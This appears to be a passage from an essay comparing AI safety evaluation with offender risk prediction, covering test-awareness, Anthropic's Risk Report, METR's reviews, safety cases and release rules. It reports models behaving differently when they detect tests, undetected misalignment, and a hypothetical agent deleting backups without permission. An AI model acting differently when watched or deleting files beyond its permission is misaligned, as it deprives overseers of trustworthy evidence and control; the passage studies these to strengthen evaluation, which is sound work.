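Training on past failures can be useful. OpenAI says that its long-running model behaved more safely in use when it improved on tests derived from real incidents, though the company gives no figures. To find out whether such training has helped, evaluators need to hold some tests back from everyone involved in it, as a researcher holds back some prisoners' records when building an instrument to predict reoffending.

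Models may also behave better when they detect a test, which would make even a held-back test misleading. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled almost all of those from traditional tests as tests. It gave that label to only 5.1% of conversations simulated by replaying real ones, and to 5.4% of real conversations. Replaying therefore seems to remove most of the clues, at least for ordinary chat. Tasks in which a model uses software tools are harder to imitate. OpenAI used another AI model to simulate the tools, and after improvements a detector could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

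### Expert reviews and safety cases

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's July 2026 models posed little risk of catastrophe. One of its claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, widespread and undetected tendency to act against Anthropic's intentions. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and the results of its tests and audits.

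The structure resembles structured professional judgment (SPJ). The report had to cover a list of topics, but no formula produced its conclusion of "very unlikely". The four kinds of evidence may also share a weakness, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed a hidden flaw in them. It would have looked for one with much the same tests and audits. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

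METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples only in the unpublished version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

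Expert judgment is most useful in cases like this. A fixed rule would have recorded that both sides rated the risk as low, but the reviewers saw that the reason for the rating would disappear as models became more capable. Nobody can score their judgment, however, because no catastrophe followed, and one would have been unlikely even if they had been badly wrong about the safeguards.

The conditions of the review were also far from ideal. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The forensic experts Murrie and colleagues studied leaned towards the side they believed had hired them, but these reviewers showed no obvious sign of doing so. A right of veto can still distort the public record,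 because readers never see the reviews a company blocks. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too.

METR had much deeper access for a second review, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A threshold works as a fixed rule only if people who examine the same evidence agree on whether a model has crossed it.

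Many companies in older industries have to present this kind of argument as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced them by November, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before its public release.

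In a safety case for the agent that deleted backups, engineers might argue that staff can safely use it under supervision. They could support this with three claims: the agent rarely tries to delete anything without permission, a monitor catches most of those attempts, and staff can restore the files within an hour. The 3,000 trials support the first claim. To test the second, engineers could stage 200 deletions and count how many the monitor catches. They could test the third with a timed recovery drill. Setting out the argument this way shows which claims lack evidence. But a safety case can also be persuasive and wrong, like the story that Hale's psychologist built on two robberies. It is strongest when each claim has passed a test that it could have failed.

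### Letting tests decide, or inspectors

The offender research most clearly supports deciding in advance how to weigh the evidence. Inconsistency made Goldberg's psychologists less accurate, and the Harris County magistrates often disagreed about similar cases. A committee deciding whether to release a model can be inconsistent in the same way, and may also have a launch date to meet. Before testing begins, the committee could decide to keep the agent out of use if the agent deletes anything without permission in more than one of 3,000 trials. It can set that limit without a table of past models, but it would need one to turn the result into a probability of serious harm.

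Nothing in the offender research shows that such a rule would be more accurate than a good inspector. Actuarial instruments have a modest lead, which comes mostly from those built on hundreds or thousands of known outcomes. Doctors, who often learn quickly whether they were right, ranked patients about as well as statistical models did. In the mathematical argument for rules, Recht also assumes that the average over many cases is what matters. A parole board makes thousands of decisions and each mistake involves one person, whereas an AI company decides about a handful of models, and every copy of a flawed model has the same flaw.

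There is a stronger case for inspection than for measurement in discovering new problems. OpenAI's tests missed its model's misbehaviour, which the company discovered by watching the model at work. Similarly, Monahan's examiner learned from an interview that Mr Smith wanted five minutes alone with his supervisor. Recht warns that relying on algorithms can erode expertise, and a safety team that only reads test scores may lose the ability to notice failures that no test covers.

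Inspectors of AI models also have advantages that parole psychologists lack. If a red-teamer gets an agent to delete a backup, a colleague can repeat the steps and see whether it happens again. Inspectors can also practise on models with planted flaws and find out at once whether they were right. The lay people in Dressel and Farid's experiment got similar immediate feedback and predicted about as well as COMPAS. Auditors could plausibly improve in the same way, but the audits of planted flaws so far haven't tested this.

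Chevalier found that assessors' summary ratings and the totals of the same items were equally accurate, and that each contained information the other lacked. This is the best support for using test results and inspectors' judgments together. It doesn't show that a written safety case prevents harm, and the offender research provides almost no evidence on that question because researchers have hardly ever tested whether using the HCR-20 reduces violence.

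A company could combine measurement and inspection. The model would first have to pass fixed tests, including some the training team had never seen. Inspectors would then examine it freely, and any serious failure they could reproduce would block its release and become a new test. But they could not clear a model that had failed a test. Anyone who wanted to relax a limit would have to record the reason, as with an override, and get approval from someone with no stake in the launch.

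When American probation officers overrode a forecast, they nearly always raised the person's risk level, and this made the forecasts worse. That finding may not apply to inspectors who block a model that has passed its tests, because a failure they can reproduce on demand has actually happened, whereas an officer's colleagues can't rerun a suspicion about a person. An officer also risks blame for being too lenient, while an AI company loses money every week it keeps a model out of use, so the company is more likely to err toward release. We can't estimate the strength of that pressure from the offender studies, because hardly anyone in them stood to profit from letting a prisoner out.
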